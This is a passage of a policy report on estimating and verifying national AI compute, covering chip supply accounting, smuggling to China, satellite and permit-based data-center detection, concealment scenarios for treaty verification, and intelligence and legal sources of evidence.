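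The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with "other" owners are about a sixth of the total. Epoch AI has no public breakdown of this category, but it believes that most of the chips belong to smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and businesses and laboratories that buy their own machines. Tesla, for instance, told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Koopmanschap and Barten correctly argue that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities, but these chips are not necessarily missing. Nvidia may well know who most of the customers in this category are.

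The remainder also depends on how accurately Epoch has estimated everything else. If the named owners' share is wrong by five percentage points, the remainder changes by a million H100-equivalents. It isn't an upper limit on what someone could hide, because Epoch assumes that none of the chips it assigns to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI ended up elsewhere. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the top of Epoch's range for the one that trained GPT-4.5, would be only 3% of the remainder and half a percent of the world total. Supply accounting can therefore bound a country's total compute, but it can't rule out one secret cluster big enough to train a frontier model.

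The method is more revealing when someone applies it to a single company and then checks the chips in person. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in transit, but the discrepancy is specific enough for an investigator to follow up.

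### Huawei's output

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer, faster 910C. Outside estimates of its production in 2025 differ by up to a factor of four. Epoch AI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds.

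Epoch suggests the department may have counted only the chips China could make entirely by itself. That would explain much of the difference, because Huawei has relied on foreign parts. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says Huawei stockpiled processor dies (the silicon at the heart of a chip) and high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect, and that TSMC produced more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. If so, 800,000 may be a fair estimate of the Ascends Huawei assembled in 2025, and 200,000 may be closer to what Chinese factories could keep making once the stockpile ran out. The department also runs the export controls, which look more effective if Huawei's output is low. Nvidia, which wants to sell in China, benefits from a high estimate because it suggests the controls only help a competitor.

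Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work it considers far more detailed, and estimates that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It converts these to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. This range looks too narrow. At Epoch's conversion rates, Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 and the Commerce Department's to at most about 150,000, both below the range. Earlier forecasts were also much lower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascends in 2025, half of what Epoch now thinks it made.

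Epoch AI estimated on its geopolitics page that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

### Smuggled chips

Analysts have to estimate chip smuggling by extrapolating from the cases that come to light. In an influential paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (summarized in CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

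The calculation multiplies the number of sellers by how many chips each one sells, and both inputs are very uncertain. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, they claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for individual cards. The report says these figures imply around 100,000 H100s for sale as of December 2024, though it calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can list chips they don't have yet, and two sellers can list the same chips.

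Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026 that combines two calculations. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One of them is based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and explicitly state in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China. Epoch discounts these cases because the allegations might be false or the chips might not have arrived. It then scales up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000.

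That adjustment depends on a guess that reporters and prosecutors have found about 25% of the smuggled compute. Epoch based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. No evidence about chips establishes the true rate. If it is 80%, most of the smuggling is already public, but if it is 10%, smugglers may have brought in more compute than China acquired legally.

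The other calculation counts sales inside China, using CNAS's method with new data, and has a median of 700,000. The two results are encouragingly close, but they rely on some of the same cases, and both may count the Supermicro servers. Epoch averages random draws from the two distributions and acknowledges that this narrows the range. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either range alone.

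ChinaTalk's estimate, 452,000 through 2025, is not independent either, because it adds 312,000 for 2025 to CNAS's figure for 2024. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 number from 240,000 after news of the Supermicro case came out. It also treats CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch AI converts them to 103,000 because about a third were older, slower A100s.

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on sellers or indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. This supports the view that smuggling is large, but customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as the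 two countries recording goods in transit differently.

It is also unclear how useful smuggled chips are. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and that nobody knows how well other engineers can repair the hardware.

### China's total

ChinaTalk adds up every source it can identify, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its figures are for roughly the end of 2025.

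| Source of compute (H100-equivalents) | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | 400,000, Nvidia only |
| Smuggled | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Chinese brands | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | 710,000, Huawei only |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | Not counted |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | About 1.8 million, by addition |

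The two columns agree on legal imports and Huawei partly because ChinaTalk took those numbers from Epoch. The largest entry, rented chips, is also the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. A companion article also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating the compute required to train and serve Chinese models. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is within a factor of ten of the true one.

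Federal Reserve staff (2026) use Epoch's data on verified computing clusters and treat their figures for China as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is undocumented.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official Chinese figure. According to a speech on the National Data Administration's website, the country's AI compute reached 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second by the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations). If this refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, surprisingly close to the American estimates and slightly below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. In 8-bit terms, it would be only 800,000. The reader didn't say which format the officials used, or whether they counted smuggled chips.

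### How a 50- to 100-fold lead becomes tenfold

IFP claims that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China but has access to only about 10 times as much. It attributes the difference to four channels. The US government has approved sales of chips such as the H200, and smugglers bring in others. TSMC and Samsung, the main foreign contract manufacturers, can make chips for companies in third countries that may be fronts for Chinese buyers. Chinese developers can also rent American chips through the cloud. IFP wants the US government to close all four channels, and a large difference between the two ratios helps its case.

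The access figure holds up reasonably well. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch traced to named owners belong to American companies, so they can serve as a rough measure of the US side. With ChinaTalk's numbers for China, the lead changes as follows:

- counting only Chinese brands, it is about 17-fold
- adding legal imports reduces it to 12
- adding smuggled chips reduces it to 9
- adding rented chips reduces it to 6

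Ten is therefore a fair summary if Chinese companies can make little use of rented chips, and too high if they can use them freely. ChinaTalk thinks they probably can't use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and data centers abroad. The reader who cited the official figure also disputed this, and the objection is convincing. The chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another, so a developer can train a model entirely inside a Malaysian data center and send back only the result. The reader thinks China's restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. Site size also matters, because a million H100-equivalents scattered across dozens of small clusters would be hard to use for one run.

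The production figure depends on what counts as Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, of which Huawei accounted for 530,000. That makes the lead over Huawei about 18-fold, well below the claimed 50. The claim holds only if Chinese production excludes chips with TSMC dies or foreign memory. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends represents what China can make alone, the lead is between 60-fold and 140-fold, depending on which model they were. American "production" means chips that US companies design and TSMC mostly makes in Taiwan, so the United States shares this lead with its partners, and the lead could shrink quickly if Taiwan's factories stopped.

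The production ratio also compares only what companies make in a year, while the access ratio depends on everything they have accumulated. China bought many of its Nvidia chips before the United States banned those models. If American companies do produce 50 to 100 times as much from now on, their lead in total compute will grow even with all four channels open at their current size.

But they may not stay at that size. The 600,000 H200s that reportedly waited in Hong Kong in 2026 would alone exceed all of China's earlier legal imports from Nvidia, measured in H100-equivalents. On the other hand, IFP's hope of a lead "well over 100x" under tighter controls assumes that China can't replace what it loses. Epoch's forecast for Huawei supports that assumption through 2028, if China doesn't get foreign memory. If Huawei finds enough memory, cutting off Nvidia's chips would give it more customers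 and more money to expand.

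## Finding data centers from imagery, power and permits

Sales records show roughly how many AI chips a country has, but not where they are. A large cluster needs a building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment, and anyone who can buy satellite images can look for these. Epoch AI launched a public database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, in November 2025. It now covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The world total comes from Epoch's chip sales figures, so any error in those carries over to this estimate. Epoch sells research and advice based on this work, but has no obvious reason to prefer high numbers to low ones.

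### From a candidate site to megawatts

Epoch usually hears of a site from the news, a company announcement or social media, often with only a rough location. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, Epoch's analysts searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They found a group of large buildings there and matched them to a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

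Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators alongside it, and an electrical substation nearby.

Permits can add detail that images lack. In the United States, backup diesel generators pollute enough to require an air-quality permit, and the application gives their number and size. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity is often close to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup, so an analyst who relied on generator capacity would underestimate their demand. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For instance, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January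 2025.

If nobody has disclosed a site's power, Epoch estimates it from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity to remove heat indicates how much power the site can use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch infers each cooling unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. On one building at Google's data center in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 MW.

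Few estimates are that accurate. Product specifications suggest that the model could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, they were 77 to 118% of that figure, but this comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch had tuned it using the same reference data. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

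The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

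Total facility power is higher than IT power because it includes cooling. To estimate it, Epoch by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else. Companies and newspapers often don't say which of the two they are reporting.

### From megawatts to chips

The next step is a division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network equipment. Epoch then converts the chips to H100-equivalents.

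Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center. Unless the company discloses this, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, Epoch would therefore assume Nvidia B200s. This method is sensible, but the resulting site estimates can't serve as an independent check on estimates of chip sales.

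### Stargate Abilene

The best-documented large site is in Abilene, Texas, where the infrastructure company Crusoe has built eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes Crusoe's disclosure that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Crusoe also disclosed that each building has 103 MW of IT power. That is about 2,060 watts per chip, which is divided by 1.74 to exclude other IT equipment, leaving roughly 1,200 watts for the chip itself. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a building holds the equivalent of 127,000 H100s.

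Epoch had six sources for total facility power, including its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The highest estimate was more than a third above the lowest, even though the site was well documented.

In Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, satellite images were most useful for working out when each building went into service. Workers began clearing land at the end of May 2024. By late September 2025, the first building looked finished and had cars parked neatly outside, while trucks and construction equipment still stood around the second. An existing 200 MW substation could power both. Crusoe announced that month that the first phase was live, but didn't say that both buildings were fully running. Epoch counted only the first as in service, and dated the second to December 24, when work on its data halls was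 due to finish, according to a state filing.

Buildings can look finished well before they are in use. An image from March 24, 2026 showed the third and fourth buildings apparently complete, and in an overview that spring Epoch AI estimated that all four were operational. But fewer cars were parked at the two new buildings, and on April 22 Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch now estimates that the other two became operational in late May. Its earlier estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity included about 250,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI probably couldn't use yet.

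On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. That is exactly 103 MW per building, which matches Crusoe's figure, though the two companies are partners and both numbers may come from the same source. Oracle wants to appear on schedule, but it also faces legal risk if it misleads investors on an earnings call. "Delivered" doesn't necessarily mean that every chip was running, though Epoch assumes they all were.

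Epoch could only estimate when the last two buildings would open. It compared their state in March with that of an earlier building and extrapolated an opening date of around November 1. A quarter of the site's headline total of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents therefore depends on that estimate.

### Huawei's Horinger site and the limits of Chinese data

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the same approach to a campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that three buildings there were operational by August 2026, with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

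Satellite images give good evidence of whether a building is running. Spinning fans leave colored smears in some images, and on cold days water vapor condenses above working cooling towers. In March 2026, Epoch saw vapor above the first building but none above another that already had cooling towers, so it didn't count the second building as running until the fans were turning in May.

The power estimate also seems reasonable. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of Epoch's findings, gives an estimate of 286 MW for four buildings, one of them not yet in use. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW.

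None of this shows which chips are inside. Epoch inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, but those sales figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's chip-ownership data assign Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group (*Methodology*, 2026), so they can't show how many went to any one site.

The type of chip affects the estimate of computing capacity more than any likely error in the megawatts. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Abilene about 1,240. If Horinger's buildings were full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the estimate based on the same cooling towers would be about 210,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei has little reason to fill its own campus with a competitor's chips, but the type of chip is uncertain at any Chinese data center whose owner could have bought smuggled ones.

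Epoch also has to guess how full the buildings are. It uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which is for the whole Horinger New Area, not for Huawei's campus. If every rack were full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

Analysts have fewer documents to correct such guesses in China than in Texas. Epoch had regulatory filings and drone images for Abilene but lists neither among its main evidence for Horinger, though a local government notice did help it date one building. Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, which removes one of the three visual clues. Architecture can also be misleading. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* describes Huawei's largest data center, a complex in Guizhou province that looks like a European town, with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge. Even a complete map of Chinese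 sites would leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How small a site can analysts find?

Finding an unknown data center is harder than measuring a known one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, the cooling equipment increasingly resembles that of ordinary buildings.

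| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center stands out because it is small for the amount of heat it produces. It fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

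The 10 MW figure comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier, an open-source program from 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were ten, the program could have found them all and still have a true miss rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With a hundred, that upper limit would be 3%. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

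The two authors acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single open analysis. They note that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that public research doesn't reflect.

Electricity records provide another way to search. Data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters and paper mills also draw a high, steady load, as do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has at least 137 of those mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. A 10 MW load therefore only makes a building a candidate. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and an operator can stay out of them by generating its own power.

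A site at the 10 MW threshold is large enough for a significant training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, which 10,000 H100s could supply in a little over four months. Grok 4 took 246 million by Epoch's estimate, which would take the same chips nearly three years. Because chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year, the amount of compute that fits under a fixed power threshold keeps growing. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, 10 MW already supports more than 12,000 H100-equivalents.

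### Hiding a large data center

A government that wanted to break an agreement would try to hide its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

The simplest disguise for a data center is probably an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. A mine or an excavated cavity hides the building, and the operator can pass off the construction as mining or civil works and generate power on site. Seismic sensors might pick up vibration from underground cooling equipment, but someone would have to place them near a site already under suspicion, and the operator could dampen the vibration.

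*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates what training a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would require. The cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. Undersea cables already carry more power than this, and seawater makes cooling easy.

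Maintenance is the main obstacle to training large models in underwater pods. Hardware faults often interrupt large training runs, as they did Meta's, and common repairs involve unplugging a part and plugging it back in. In today's underwater pods, a failed part stays broken until a ship raises the whole pod. A state could install a large surplus of parts and connections to work around failures, but this would be expensive and delay the training run. Nobody has independently verified an underwater pod as large as 2 MW.

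Once such a cluster was running, satellites would probably not notice its heat. The warming at the surface is approximately

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

Teague and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a cluster only 100 meters wide releases 200 MW of heat and mixing is limited to the top 10 meters of water. Even then, a current of 0.17 meters a second would keep the warming to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. The surface of a calm lake could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so the operator would have to avoid sheltered water.

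Listening for the cluster isn't much easier. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor could hear them from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometers away. That would usually put the sensor inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so an inspector would probably need active sonar to confirm what was there.

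An undersea cluster would be far easier to detect during construction than after it was finished. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Analysts can track these ships by satellite and by their radio transponders. Few shipyards can build large pressure-resistant hulls. But someone would have to be watching at the time, and a cluster finished before an agreement took effect could escape notice, at least until it needed repairs.

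Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are easier ways to cheat. This seems right, but they compare those options only briefly. Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the subjects their paper doesn't investigate enough. The public literature is therefore weakest on the two methods a government would be most likely to choose.

### Splitting a training run across sites

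A government could also split a training run among many small sites instead of building one large one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a run that needs 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the 10 MW threshold, in the range where Clymer's program had no test cases.

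Training across sites is already possible. Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers linked by its own high-speed network. Sites with slower connections can exchange updates less often, though so far researchers have shown this mainly in small experiments. As an illustration, Scher and Thiergart suppose that distributing training raises its cost by 30%, which they think a state would accept. They say they have only a cursory knowledge of the research on distributed training, so the figure isn't a forecast.

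Splitting the run has a disadvantage for the cheater that the paper doesn't discuss. Each new site adds staff, shipments and another chance of discovery. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding any given site, and the chances were independent, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. One undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips would be enough to start an investigation, even if they didn't find the other 19. With a 1% chance per site, the overall chance would be only 18%. The result depends on how well agencies can find sites of about 6 MW, which no public study has measured.

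### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend that inspectors focus on chips. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict international limits on AI, and they assume the cheater is a well-funded state.

One argument is that the data centers that matter may be impossible to find reliably. A state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips and their cooling, and power them without building anything new. About 500 existing data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, and the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more.

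They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, data centers used more than 80% of their electricity for work other than AI. A rule requiring countries to declare every data center above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway.

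Advanced chips are easier to track from the start because fewer than 20 factories make them. A tracking system could register each chip at the factory and monitor it from then on.

This is persuasive for new chips, but a registry that began today would depend on owners to declare the millions of chips they already have. Chip tracking also requires cooperation from manufacturers and governments, so satellites remain one of the few tools a government can use on a rival that has agreed to nothing. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, and think watching data centers may be enough where nobody is trying hard to cheat, as in domestic regulation.

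### Who is using the chips, and for what

Even a good estimate of a site's power doesn't show how its chips are used. Abilene has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. At the 35% utilization that Meta's chip-hours imply, the whole site could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than five times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. But OpenAI could be using it to serve ChatGPT, to run thousands of small experiments, or to train part of a model while other sites train the rest. The site's contribution to any particular final run could be anything from zero to that maximum.

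Electricity readings would narrow this only slightly. Epoch AI says that the sites it tracks typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, and a busy inference site can draw as much power as a training site. Some campuses also mix AI with other work. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed one gigawatt, of which AI uses only about half.

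Satellite images can't show who is using a data center either. Colossus 1 could have looked the same after Anthropic rented it from SpaceXAI in 2026. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the entries for 2024 and early 2025. A reader who took the table as a history would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was using the cluster then, when its rival was.

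DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia shows how much analysts must rely on evidence other than imagery, power and permits. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). The site could eventually reach about one gigawatt and may partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes all this to unnamed people familiar with the project, not to DeepSeek. Once the cooling equipment is in place, outsiders will be able to check the site's power capacity from satellite images. They won't be able to check whether the chips are used only for inference, because DeepSeek could start training on them at any time without altering the building.

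## What governments collect through agents, intercepts, trade records and law

DeepSeek's engineers, job logs and contracts could show whether it will train models at its Inner Mongolia site, which satellite images can't. To get such evidence, governments can recruit agents, intercept messages, search trade and company records, and use the law to demand documents. Legal investigations leave public records, but agencies keep nearly everything about their agents and intercepts secret, so outsiders can only reason about what those sources would know and read proposals for expanding their use.

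### Human sources

An engineer who worked on a final run might know its active parameters, training tokens, chips and duration, which is enough to estimate compute with both formulas and compare the results. Most employees know less. An accountant may know how much the computing cost but not which chips the run used, and a technician may know the size of the cluster but not how much of it the run used. Meta trained its 405B model on only part of a cluster, so an estimate based on the whole cluster would have been 50% too high.

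Human sources can also lie, or repeat gossip as though they had seen it. For example, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. US agencies relied on his claims before the 2003 invasion, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made them up. A false report of a secret training cluster could also be hard to disprove if the source didn't say where the cluster was.

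### Intercepted communications

Signals intelligence includes intercepting messages and taking data from computers. At an AI developer, the most valuable target would probably be the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. These logs record how many chips each job used and for how long, even for models the company never releases. An analyst would still have to estimate utilization and work out which jobs belonged to the final run.

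Emails and memos are weaker evidence because they may describe plans that later changed. Authentic documents can also be wrong. An agency that intercepted OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, for example, would have only one company's guess about another. Encryption and isolated networks may also keep an agency from obtaining such documents.

IFP wants the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency to devote human sources and interception to Chinese AI. Its proposed targets are regulators, lab executives, lead researchers, semiconductor companies, and the labs' IT systems and suppliers. The proposal doesn't reveal how much of this the agencies already do. Outsiders can't judge whether the US government has a well-placed source in any Chinese lab, or how often such sources have been right.

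A bill in Congress, the China AI Power Report Act, would require the secretaries of commerce and state to assess China's chips, data centers, computing capacity and models every year for three years. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* notes that the report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The public would see the government's estimates but perhaps not the evidence for them. A House committee approved its version of the bill 47–0 in January 2026, and two senators introduced theirs in August.

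### Trade, company and bank records

Customs records list goods, values and recipients, but smugglers can hide the real buyer. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that restricted chips can pass through distributors, shell companies and freight forwarders, so investigators have to look beyond the first recipient on the shipping form. Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and argues for tighter controls.

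Export licenses are more informative because they name the intended buyer. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to companies with Chinese ties. According to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May 11, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 of those, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000.

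Approval doesn't mean a chip was sold, however, and Nvidia says it made only "limited shipments". Counting every approved chip as delivered would nearly triple ChinaTalk's figure for China's legal imports. The 3.4 million figure gives some idea of demand, but it is an even less reliable measure of what China received.

Company records can reveal who controls a private business and how fast it is growing. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) reports that C4ADS, a Washington research group, used them to identify who had controlled Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider, since March 2023. Singapore's records also show that Megaspeed's assets grew roughly 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. Its revenue rose from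 zero to more than $294 million.

By a rough calculation, $294 million would pay for 147 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, or about 17,000 chips running all year, while $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. If Megaspeed was mainly renting out chips, either most of them arrived late in the year or many brought in no revenue. But the company may have had other income, and its assets presumably included more than chips. The totals don't show who the customers were or what they ran.

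Bank records could help analysts estimate the size of a training run. Payments to a cloud company show who paid, how much and when, and an analyst can convert the money into chip-hours. This fails if a subsidiary or reseller makes the payment, or if one bill covers both training and inference. Banks in the United States have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but the reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether officials have ever used them to make such an estimate.

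When a Chinese university or government body invites bids for a computing cluster, it publishes a procurement notice that may give the chip model, quantity and location. The notice shows what the buyer wanted, which may differ from what arrived. Private developers such as DeepSeek matter most, but they don't have to publish their purchases this way, so the notices are least useful for tracking them.

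### Investigations and whistleblowers

The Megaspeed case is the best public example of how an export investigation gathers evidence. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. By June 2025, Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list. The government opened a criminal investigation that year. US officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive.

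Records that a company produces under legal pressure are unusually good evidence, because falsifying them can be a crime. The timeline deserves more caution because the departments released it while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was facing criticism for not putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which gave them a reason to emphasize how much they had done.

Legal powers also have limited reach. A subpoena, which orders someone to hand over documents or testify, works well against Nvidia but poorly against a lab in Hangzhou. In Singapore or Malaysia, American investigators depend on the local government or the company's consent. AP reports that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The company is paying for the count, although a false one could worsen its legal position.

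Investigations are also slow. The Megaspeed case was still open in November 2026, about two years after it began, while a final training run usually takes a few months. The senators behind the China AI Power Report Act say smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, and they want to extend the deadline for bringing cases from five years to ten. Investigators can establish what happened to a shipment of chips, but rarely in time to warn anyone about a run in progress.

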